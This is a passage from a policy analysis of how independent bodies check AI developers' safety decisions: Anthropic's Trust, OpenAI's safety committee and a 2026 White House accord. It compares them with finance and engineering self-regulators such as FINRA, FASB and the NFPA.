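But the veto is part of the policy, so the directors would only have to consult the Trust before deleting it. Anthropic also writes the report. If it argued that a model's risk was low in absolute terms, the decision would not rest on marginal risk and would not need the Trust's approval. Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board to approve every deployment above a set level of capability, a simpler check that would have placed little burden on Anthropic.

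A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions. The required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power over the board. Anthropic reasoned that the design was experimental and might need correcting, especially in the early years.

Some override is reasonable, since without one a badly chosen group of trustees could control the board indefinitely and pick like-minded successors. But stockholders hold this override, and they have more to gain from a profitable release than almost anyone else. The Trust exists partly to protect the company's decisions from that kind of pressure. How much protection remains depends on the size of the supermajority and on how widely the voting shares are spread. Also requiring the agreement of someone with no financial stake, such as a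 court or a public official, would still allow corrections and would make the override harder for investors to use for their own benefit.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, after a 90-day review of its safety practices, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into what it called an independent "Board oversight committee". PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* reported that company leaders would brief the committee on safety assessments for major models, and that the committee would oversee launches with the full board and could delay a release over safety concerns. The committee was separate from OpenAI's managers, but its members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, and PhoneArena questioned how independent it could be.

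Two state governments strengthened the committee's position a year later. Because OpenAI began as a non-profit, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say in its restructuring. In October 2025 they allowed it to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, on several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

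The committee now belongs to the Foundation, and its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

This last condition matters because OpenAI can rewrite its own safety framework. The committee can still stop a dangerous model after the company has raised a threshold to let the model through. If it could stop only what the framework forbids, it would lose some of its power each time OpenAI loosened the framework. OpenAI also cannot remove the committee's power merely by editing a policy, because it gave undertakings to two attorneys general.

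The committee has power only over releases, though, so a weakened threshold stays weakened unless OpenAI restores it. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the committee's performance. If it lets through a model that the old threshold would have stopped, they may not be able to tell whether it examined the evidence and found the model safe or gave in to commercial pressure. A fixed rule would make its decisions easier to judge, because anyone with the test results could check whether the model had passed.

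### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to build similar checks into their own organisations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the document "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

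The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and that keep them from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
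3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The third commitment could improve on current practice, in which developers do much of their own safety testing. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring system to flag only the most blatant requests for help with a pathogen. If the system flags those reliably, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. The auditor's task under the Accord does not include judging the standard itself, such as whether the system should flag more requests.

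The signatories did not agree on a shared standard either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The published terms give users, independent experts and public-interest groups no vote in those meetings. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

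Officials met the companies again on 3 December 2026, and the White House then announced deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have "minimum internal standards" for them, and would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

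The companies were to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor that started early could help improve a draft. But each company would write its own minimum standards, choose its auditor and presumably pay it, and nothing in the announced terms stops a company from lowering a standard after a bad report. A financial auditor is in a stronger position here because its client did not write the accounting rules.

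### A body that judges answers about control

The Accord asks each company to build its own checks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that an outside body judge whether such checks have any real effect. It calls on AI developers, and the organisations that fund, regulate or use their systems, to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

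An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. If it has done neither, it may say so. The number might be how many decisions changed after a challenge. The paper treats this as a better measure than the number of stops, because a high number of stops could result from either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on.

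The body would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety research, public health, institutional investment and law. It would publish each answer with a reasoned judgement on whether the answer meets the requirements, and update its judgements every six months. It would not inspect models, certify them as safe or set standards. The paper compares the body to Lagrådet, a council of senior Swedish judges who say publicly whether a proposed law is sound but cannot block it.

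This design has more independent funding and removal rules than any of the bodies above. Laboratories and large investors would pay a levy into a common pool, with no contributor supplying more than 20 percent. The body would have two years of funding committed before its first judgement. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No laboratory or fund under judgement would have a seat. However, the paper does not settle who would choose the first members, and that choice could shape the body for years because those members would also decide whether to remove one another.

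Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for little because they intend this as an early step. A single laboratory could publish its answers without waiting for its rivals, and would reveal how it makes decisions rather than what its models can do. A contract giving an outsider power to stop certain actions would come later, and legislation after that. To support starting small, they collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervisors, and found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. This is weak evidence, because they chose the examples to illustrate their principles, and a collection of safeguards that lasted cannot show how many others started small and failed. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

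Their criticism of existing arrangements is more persuasive. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, has known steps for escalating a concern, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They say Anthropic's plan includes none of these. They add that a supervisor must also use its powers. The Swiss supervisor FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

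The proposed body could not stop a company from changing its safety standard unilaterally. A company could apparently satisfy the body by naming the executive who can rewrite the standard and admitting that nobody outside the company can stop that person. Customers and legislators would at least have that admission in writing, but it would not make the standard harder to weaken.

The paper's proposal also makes it difficult to keep the body out of standard-setting. Each laboratory would publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what must be complete before the next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the independent body, rather than the laboratory, to define what counts as a completed review. That definition would settle much of what the rule requires, so the body would set part of the standard. The laboratory would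 still write the rest of the rule and, until a contract or law made it binding, could change it before the next model was ready.

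## Finance: FINRA, FASB and the agency above them

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces their rules. Brokers therefore cannot rewrite the rules themselves from one product to the next, and FINRA must file every change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), also a private body, writes the accounting standards for American companies but has no power to punish anyone. Together the two bodies show what a public agency adds to a private rule-maker, and the limits of that protection.

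### One rule change, step by step

In 2022 a broker had fifteen minutes to report a corporate bond trade to TRACE, the system through which FINRA publishes bond prices. FINRA wanted to cut the limit to one minute so that investors would see prices sooner.

Proposals can come from FINRA's staff, a brokerage, an investor or the SEC. FINRA says its staff research the idea and estimate its economic effects, then typically take it to advisory committees. Separate committees for small and large firms review it before the board votes, so the industry sees a proposal well before the public does.

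The board can send the proposal straight to the SEC or first publish it for comment, usually for one to two months. It published the bond proposal for comment in August 2022. Firms objected that one minute was too short for trades that people negotiate and enter by hand. FINRA added exceptions for manual trades and for firms that trade very little, and filed the amended proposal in January 2024.

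Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires that filing. The SEC publishes the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public generally has 21 days to comment. SEC staff can ask for changes, and if a change is substantial, the proposal goes back to FINRA's board. FINRA amended the bond proposal again in July 2024, according to the SEC's list of filings. The SEC approved it that September, close to the end of the 240 days it generally has to decide.

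The SEC has to judge whether a change is consistent with the Exchange Act, which requires, among other things, that FINRA's rules protect investors. It can disapprove the change, but at this stage it cannot substitute its own wording. Section 19(c) gives it a separate power to add to or delete FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking. If the SEC does not act by the deadline, the law treats the change as approved, whether it loosens or tightens the rules.

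FINRA also has a faster route for fee changes, administrative changes and stated interpretations of an existing rule. These can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. In 2024 the SEC suspended a FINRA fee meant to recover the past costs of a market-wide trading database, and opened proceedings on whether to approve the fee.

The most useful detail for AI is how FINRA can interpret its own rules. It must publicly file any interpretation it wants to announce, and the SEC can stop it, unless the interpretation is "reasonably and fairly implied" by the existing wording. This exception leaves FINRA's staff some discretion. An AI developer, by contrast, can decide privately what counts as a "release" under its own framework.

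The bond rule took about 25 months from first notice to approval, longer than most tests of AI models stay useful. The SEC took only about eight of those months, and FINRA spent the other seventeen on its own consultation, which the law did not require.

### Why a broker cannot amend the rule or escape it

A brokerage that finds the one-minute limit too expensive can comment, lobby the SEC, and vote for some of the governors on FINRA's board, which has elected seats reserved for small, mid-sized and large firms. But FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors, so the industry governors cannot win a vote on their own, even if they all agree.

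Federal law requires only fair representation of the members and at least one director from outside the industry. The public majority comes from FINRA's by-laws, but the law treats by-laws as rules, so FINRA cannot drop the majority without filing that change with the SEC too. Anthropic left its Trust's veto without this protection by putting it in a policy the directors can amend.

How well a public majority serves the public still depends on who the public governors are. A retired brokerage executive, for example, can meet a formal test of independence and still see most questions as a broker would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reports concern about "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public members gradually pull a board away from public priorities.

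Resigning would not help the brokerage either. According to Lawfare, FINRA is the only registration option for a broker-dealer, and every firm and registered representative must belong to it to trade securities. Public companies, by contrast, can choose between stock exchanges with different rules. A rule-maker that competes for members has a reason to be lenient, but FINRA has no competitors.

Some firms can leave FINRA by changing their business and becoming investment advisers, which give advice for a fee and register with the SEC or a state instead. A law that made AI developers join a standards body could be avoided in a similar way, and developers would have an incentive to keep their models just outside its definition of a frontier model.

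FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's, also comes from industry fees. A member that withholds its share loses the right to trade, but FINRA still depends on the industry as a whole, because its fee income would fall if the brokerage business shrank.

FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and can bar an individual from the business. Expulsion normally closes a brokerage.

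### FINRA's record

The best evidence of industry influence concerns FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw both brokers and the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices, which they keep, cannot fall below a quarter of a dollar.

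Two outside academics noticed the pattern in public data, but a government agency with legal powers was needed to act on it. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the NASD for failing to enforce its rules against the dealers and for letting them have too much influence over how it was run. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years and to fill at least half of its board from outside the industry. FINRA's public majority comes from that settlement.

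Critics say that FINRA, which replaced the NASD in 2007, is still too gentle with large firms. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects several of their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. Stricter rules would not change the behaviour of a firm that reasons this way.

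FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought qualified, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG sells advice to securities litigation firms, which may benefit from such findings, and FINRA may have known things about the 13 firms that the public records did not show. Still, it is hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms if the rule was working as intended.

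A larger study, by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), used FINRA's public database to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found new jobs in the industry within a year. The study shows that many advisers with a record kept working in an industry from which FINRA has the power to bar them, but it does not show that FINRA caused this or that a government agency would have done better.

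The dispute is now about FINRA's rulebook. In April 2025 FINRA launched FINRA Forward, a programme to modernise it. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reports the complaint that the programme is a "path towards securities industry appeasement". Witnesses at the March 2026 hearing generally agreed that FINRA should remain independent but that the SEC should supervise it more closely.

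Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, similarly argued in a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, that self-regulation in finance has historically worked only under public oversight. The Nasdaq case fits his argument. The argument is harder to test across the whole period, because the SEC has overseen American brokers and exchanges since the 1930s, which leaves no modern unsupervised group for comparison. The SEC also did not prevent FINRA from being lenient at times. On this evidence, public oversight looks necessary but not sufficient.

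Defenders of self-regulation answer that a government agency alone would do worse. In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, Selig (2026) said that modern markets are "too complex, too fast-moving, and too interconnected" for agencies to oversee by themselves. Selig chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the government agency that regulates futures and similar contracts. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has likewise called for a structure with "more industry voice", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*.

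The argument from expertise is persuasive for drafting rules. Brokers knew which bond trades people still entered by hand, and FINRA's first proposal had not allowed for them. The argument is much weaker for letting experts decide penalties, because people who know the business tend to have friends in it. The argument from speed is also weaker than it sounds, given how long the bond rule took.

### FASB and the accounting levy

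Brokers share power over their rules, but the companies that must follow FASB's standards have no seats reserved for them on its board. FASB's seven members work full time and must cut ties with previous employers. They come from backgrounds such as auditing, investing, business and academia, but they don't vote as delegates of those groups. A separate body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, appoints them and manages the money, so that the people who raise funds and choose members do not write standards.

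FASB's authority comes from the SEC. Under its rules, the SEC presumes that a company's financial statements are misleading if they depart from generally accepted accounting principles, and since 1973 it has looked to FASB to define those principles. The SEC approves each FINRA rule but not each FASB standard, though it can overrule FASB or withdraw its recognition.

Until 2002 FASB lived partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, the same people whose books its standards governed. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and section 109 replaced the contributions with a compulsory levy on companies with publicly traded securities. Each company pays in proportion to its market value:

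company's share = total levy × (company's market value ÷ market value of all companies that pay)

If the levy were $40 million, a company with 1 percent of the total market value would pay $400,000, whether or not it liked the last standard. The levy cannot exceed the budget it is meant to cover, and the SEC reviews it every year, so some dependence on the SEC has replaced the dependence on individual companies.

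The Act also requires any accounting body the SEC recognises to be able to act on changes promptly by majority vote, among other conditions. From 1991 to 2002, FASB had needed five of its seven votes to pass a new standard. Companies unhappy with the flow of new standards had pressed for this supermajority rule, and on some questions the existing standards suited them very well.

### Stock options, 1994

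Executive pay was one of those questions. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company grants an executive options to buy one million shares at the current price of $20, and a standard pricing model values the options at $7 each, or $7 million in total. Under the rules of the early 1990s, the company usually recorded no expense, because the executive would gain nothing by using the options that day.

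In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies record the estimated value of employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, objected that the estimates were unreliable and that lower reported profits would make it harder for young firms to raise money. A standards board should want to hear the first objection, which is about measurement, but the second is about the consequences of telling investors something true.

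The companies took both to Congress. On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the plan. The resolution had no legal force, but Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill requiring the SEC to vote on every new FASB standard, which would have ended FASB's control over the text of its standards. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, also pressed FASB to drop the plan. In December FASB gave up on mandatory expensing. Its 1995 standard encouraged expensing but required only that companies disclose the figure in a footnote. Levitt later called his part in this his biggest mistake at the SEC.

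FASB tried again after Enron, and in 2004 it required companies to expense stock options. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five top executives, but the Senate never passed it. By then the levy funded FASB, and it could not lose contributions over the issue. But the accounting scandals had also changed what voters and investors would tolerate, and many companies had already begun to expense options voluntarily, so the levy does not explain most of FASB's success.

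### Fair value, 2009

The levy gave FASB little protection in the financial crisis. FASB's fair-value standard defined an asset's value as the price the owner would get by selling it in an orderly transaction. When the market for mortgage securities froze, the few remaining prices were very low, and banks had to report enormous losses on securities they did not plan to sell. The banks said panic had set those prices and the reported losses were making it worse.

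Congress had already ordered the SEC to study the question. In December 2008 the SEC advised against suspending the standard and concluded that fair-value accounting did not appear to have played a meaningful role in that year's bank failures. But it recommended clearer guidance for inactive markets and better rules for recording losses.

On 12 March 2009 members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that if FASB did not act quickly, Congress would. A separate bill proposed to move oversight of accounting standards from the SEC to a new board. On 17 March FASB published proposals with a comment period of about two weeks, and on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing, it voted for them.

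One change gave companies more room to treat a market price as the product of a distressed sale and rely on their own models. The other changed where a loss appeared in their accounts. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a security, now expects to collect payments worth $85, and could sell it today for only $50. If the bank had to recognise a lasting loss under the old rule, it deducted the full $50 from its profits. Under the new rule, it deducted only the $15 it expected never to collect, provided it did not intend to sell and probably would not have to. It recorded the other $35 in a separate account, where losses mostly did not reduce a bank's regulatory capital under the rules at the time. The board approved this second change by three votes to two.

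It is hard to classify this case as learning or pressure. The SEC had found real faults in the guidance before the hearing, and a security that will probably pay $85 is not obviously worth $50. But the subcommittee set the deadline, and the people who wanted the change stood to gain from it immediately. FASB might well have adopted something similar after a year of work, but it had only three weeks, and outsiders cannot tell which parts of the text it would have kept after a longer review.

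In both episodes FASB followed its own procedure and its own members cast the votes. The companies got the text changed by finding someone who could threaten FASB's existence. An AI standards body with a levy, independent members and careful appointment rules would be vulnerable to the same pressure if a legislature could abolish it, as a legislature in a democracy usually can. A long minimum comment period may help a little, because it would have made the three-week timetable impossible without a new law or an open breach of the rules.

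### What the Constitution lets a private body do

Some of the power that protects FINRA's rules from brokers may be unconstitutional. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. In the best-known case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with the representatives of a majority of miners, fix working hours for every producer. The Supreme Court struck this down, despite the two-thirds threshold and the miners' consent, because it let some companies regulate their unwilling competitors.

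Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law, under which private boards proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A private body may therefore do much of the work as long as it stays subordinate to a public one. FINRA's rule-making was built on that pattern.

FINRA's enforcement is less secure. In 2022 it sanctioned the brokerage Alpine Securities for breaking its rules and ordered it to stop. Alpine sued, and while the case was pending FINRA moved to expel the firm in an expedited proceeding. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the case or the deadline for seeking review had passed. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that the court found Alpine was likely to succeed on its private nondelegation claim and faced irreparable harm.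 The SEC could have reversed an expulsion later, but that would have done little for a brokerage that had already closed.

The ruling was narrow. *D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings*, a commentary in Notice & Comment, stresses that the court avoided the larger questions about FINRA. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. That month, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*, FINRA amended its rules so that many expulsions take effect only after the SEC's review, though FINRA can impose interim restrictions to protect customers.

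Alpine's broader challenge has failed so far. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and held that FINRA is a private entity, so the president need not appoint its officers. The eighth count claimed that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial. She held that her court had no jurisdiction over that count. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) notes that, under her ruling, the firms would have to bring it directly in an appeals court.

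Horse racing has produced the sharper conflict. In 2020 Congress authorized a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" them, a power modelled on the SEC's power over FINRA's rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have found its rule-making provisions constitutional.

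The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, carry out searches and levy fines, and the FTC reviews a penalty only after it is imposed. The Sixth Circuit upheld this arrangement again in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes the court's chief judge as saying that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". The court reasoned that an agency that can rewrite the rules can use that power to control how the private body enforces them. The Eighth Circuit had reached the same result in 2024.

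On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected that reasoning for the second time. The Supreme Court had told it to reconsider in light of a 2025 decision that upheld a private administrator's role in a telephone subsidy fund. The Fifth Circuit said the subsidy administrator was only an adviser, whereas the racing Authority acts against people without the FTC's prior agreement. It also distinguished the Authority from FINRA, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

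FINRA therefore looks legally safer than the racing Authority, even in the least friendly court. But Morgan (2026) says that "FINRA itself is unconstitutional" in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation against a plan for a similar AI body. No appeals court has ruled that FINRA is unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court may settle the enforcement question. Oklahoma and other states asked it in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government filed its response on 28 August (*Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, so the Authority has kept operating in most of that court's territory. Litigants keep filing new challenges. *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reports that a Florida trainer asked a federal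 court in October 2026 to throw out his doping penalties, arguing that he had been denied a jury and that a private regulator had overstepped its authority.

If Congress compelled AI developers to obey a private standards body, the legally safest design under these rulings would give a public agency the final say over the text and real control over penalties before they take effect. The agency would then control the standard, and the private body would be only as independent as the agency. The Supreme Court's removal ruling of June 2026 very probably covers the SEC's commissioners too, which would weaken that agency's independence. A president who wanted a looser standard could replace the commissioners, and their successors could change the text through the SEC's own rulemaking, even if the private board disagreed.

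Each added government control also brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out. Congress could avoid much of the constitutional problem by leaving membership voluntary, since the doctrine concerns power over unwilling parties. But a developer that disliked a new safeguard could then resign and release its model anyway, whereas a broker cannot resign from FINRA and keep trading for customers.

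## Technical codes for fire, electricity and pressure vessels

Private engineering codes can also become binding when governments adopt them as law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets out how to wire American buildings safely. The NFPA cannot fine a manufacturer or close a builder's business. Its code is binding mainly because state and local governments have adopted it, so resigning from the NFPA does not exempt anyone.

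### One change to the electrical code

A proposal to extend shock protection for electric-vehicle chargers went through every stage of the NFPA's procedure for the 2026 edition. The protective device, a ground-fault circuit interrupter, cuts the power when a few thousandths of an ampere leak from a circuit, possibly through a person. Most chargers already contain a similar device with different settings. An opponent of the change posted the appeal letter and part of the ruling on an electricians' forum (brycenesbitt, 2025, *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*).

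Anyone can propose a change at the public input stage. According to a Motor Trend article quoted in *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*, the person who proposed this change later said on a podcast that he had meant it as a joke. The proposal went to Code-Making Panel 12, which has 21 voting members.

A panel needs only a simple majority to act at a drafting meeting. PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development* explains that proposals the panel rejects at its first meeting go no further, while those it accepts go to a written ballot. The ballot has a higher threshold. A revision needs a simple majority of all eligible members and two-thirds of the ballots returned, according to Caldwell (2025) in *NEC® CMP-12 Second Draft FINAL Ballot Results (A2025)*. Ballot papers from the NFPA (2025) show that a separate committee, which keeps the code's parts consistent, needs three-quarters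 of returned ballots for its own changes.

The NFPA then published the draft for public comment. Several commenters wrote that the panel had not properly consulted charger manufacturers, many of whom instruct installers not to put such a device upstream of the charger. Even the original proposer asked the panel to reverse its decision. The panel kept the requirement, and its second draft passed the ballot in January 2025.

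Opponents could still ask members at the NFPA's annual meeting to accept or reject text already on the record, but, as Electrical Contractor notes, they could not submit anything new. The NFPA's motions report (2025) shows that officials combined five identical motions on the charger rule, one of them from Tesla, into a single vote. The motion failed in Las Vegas in June 2025. If members pass a motion that introduces new wording, the panel has to ballot it again, but not if the motion only restores the previous edition's text.

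The last stage is an appeal to the NFPA's Standards Council. The appellants, backed by Honda, Rivian and other companies, argued that the panel had given no technical grounds for the change. They cited field tests in which one type of electric school bus could not charge through the required device. On 20 August 2025 the Council found "a clear and substantial basis" for overturning the result, and the rule went back to its 2023 wording.

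It is hard to say whether the rule was dropped because of lessons from experience or because of pressure. Carmakers and charging companies stood to save money, but the school buses really had failed to charge. A representative of Schneider Electric, which sells circuit breakers, spoke for the rule. The Council could avoid choosing between these interests by asking whether the panel had justified its decision, and according to brycenesbitt, the rule "died on process grounds not technical grounds".

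An AI standards body would need to apply this test carefully, because here it removed an added safeguard. The appellants pointed out that nobody had reported an injury that the new rule would have prevented. That argument is reasonable for chargers, since millions are already in use, but it would be a poor one for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the safeguard is meant to prevent the first case.

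In another dispute over the same edition, the Council sided with a panel against the members. Code-Making Panel 6 had twice approved a thinner gauge of copper-clad aluminium wire for small circuits. Members at the June meeting voted to remove it, on a motion from Cerro Wire, which makes copper wire. According to *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors* (brycenesbitt, 2025), the Council rejected a claim that the vote was rigged. It still set the vote aside, because nobody had submitted data that contradicted the panel's research, and the wire is now in the code.

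The Standards Council therefore controls the electrical code, even though hundreds of other people vote on it. The NFPA's board of directors appoints the Council's members. An AI standards body that copied this procedure could balance every panel perfectly and still leave control with whoever appoints the appeal body.

### The balance rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits American standards bodies, including the NFPA, and sets their minimum procedures in its Essential Requirements. Under the January 2025 edition (ANSI, 2025), no single interest category should make up more than a third of a committee working on safety standards, or a majority of a committee working on other standards.

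The cap is flexible, because ANSI describes the figures as the "historical" criteria for balance and can approve a different formula. If a committee is out of balance and has no approved alternative, the standards body must seek out more participants, but the text does not require the committee to stop work. ANSI also forbids any one interest from dominating the process, but it requires a test for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing.

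Committees must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. They classify members by the interests of their employers or sponsors and may not invent categories to get around the balance rule. ANSI requires members to disclose outside funding so that the committee can classify them correctly. On an AI committee, a safety consultant whose main client is a developer should count with the developers.

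ANSI does not fix a voting threshold, but its example requires most of the committee to take part and two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve. Under that rule, a group with exactly a third of the seats cannot block a change that all the other members vote for. On a panel of 21, seven opponents leave fourteen votes in favour, which is exactly two-thirds. But two members of Panel 12 did not return their ballots in January 2025. If two supporters on a panel of 21 did not vote, a revision would need thirteen of the nineteen votes and could get only twelve, so absences can give a capped group a veto. An AI body could guard against this by letting substitutes vote for absent members, or by setting the cap somewhat below a third.

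A balanced committee can also leave out the people it is meant to protect. The NFPA (2024) listed the members of a committee for its Fire Code by interest: six manufacturers, six special experts, five enforcers, three users, and one member each for insurance, installers, labour and testing laboratories. Manufacturers held a quarter of the seats, well under the cap, but consumers had no seat.

At the international bodies ISO and IEC, national standards organisations vote, not interest groups. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If forty participating countries vote, a draft passes by 30 to 10 and fails by 29 to 11.

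### The packed meeting of 1980

In 1980 the NFPA's members voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside walls. Steel conduit dominated the market. A professional panel had approved the proposal, which needed only a majority at the annual meeting.

Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees whose jobs had nothing to do with electrical products. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on memberships, registration and travel. At the meeting, their leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. The members rejected the proposal by four votes, 394 to 390.

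Indian Head, whose subsidiary made the plastic conduit, appealed within the NFPA, but the board rejected the appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury found that Allied had cost it $3.8 million in profits, which the law triples.

Allied relied on a doctrine that protects people who lobby the government, even when they do so to hurt a competitor. It argued that influencing the NFPA was much like influencing a legislature, because states routinely adopted the electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two because no government had given the NFPA official authority and some of the people voting had a financial interest in the outcome. A company that has such an interest and takes part in the decision therefore has no immunity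 for the effect the standard itself has on the market.

The NFPA allowed plastic conduit in low buildings in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987. Today only people who have belonged to the NFPA for at least 180 days can vote at the meeting, so last-minute recruitment no longer works. But a company could still sign people up half a year ahead, and turnout can be low. In June 2026 a motion on the code for petrol stations passed by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026), so another 55 opponents would have defeated it. The Standards Council is now a stronger protection against packing than the 180-day rule, since it has shown that it will overturn a members' vote that lacks technical support.

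### The interpretation of 1971

The consensus procedure protects only the text of a code, and a company can sometimes get what it wants without changing that text. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the code for boilers and pressure vessels. One paragraph of the code required a boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel began selling one with a short time delay. In 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important customer.

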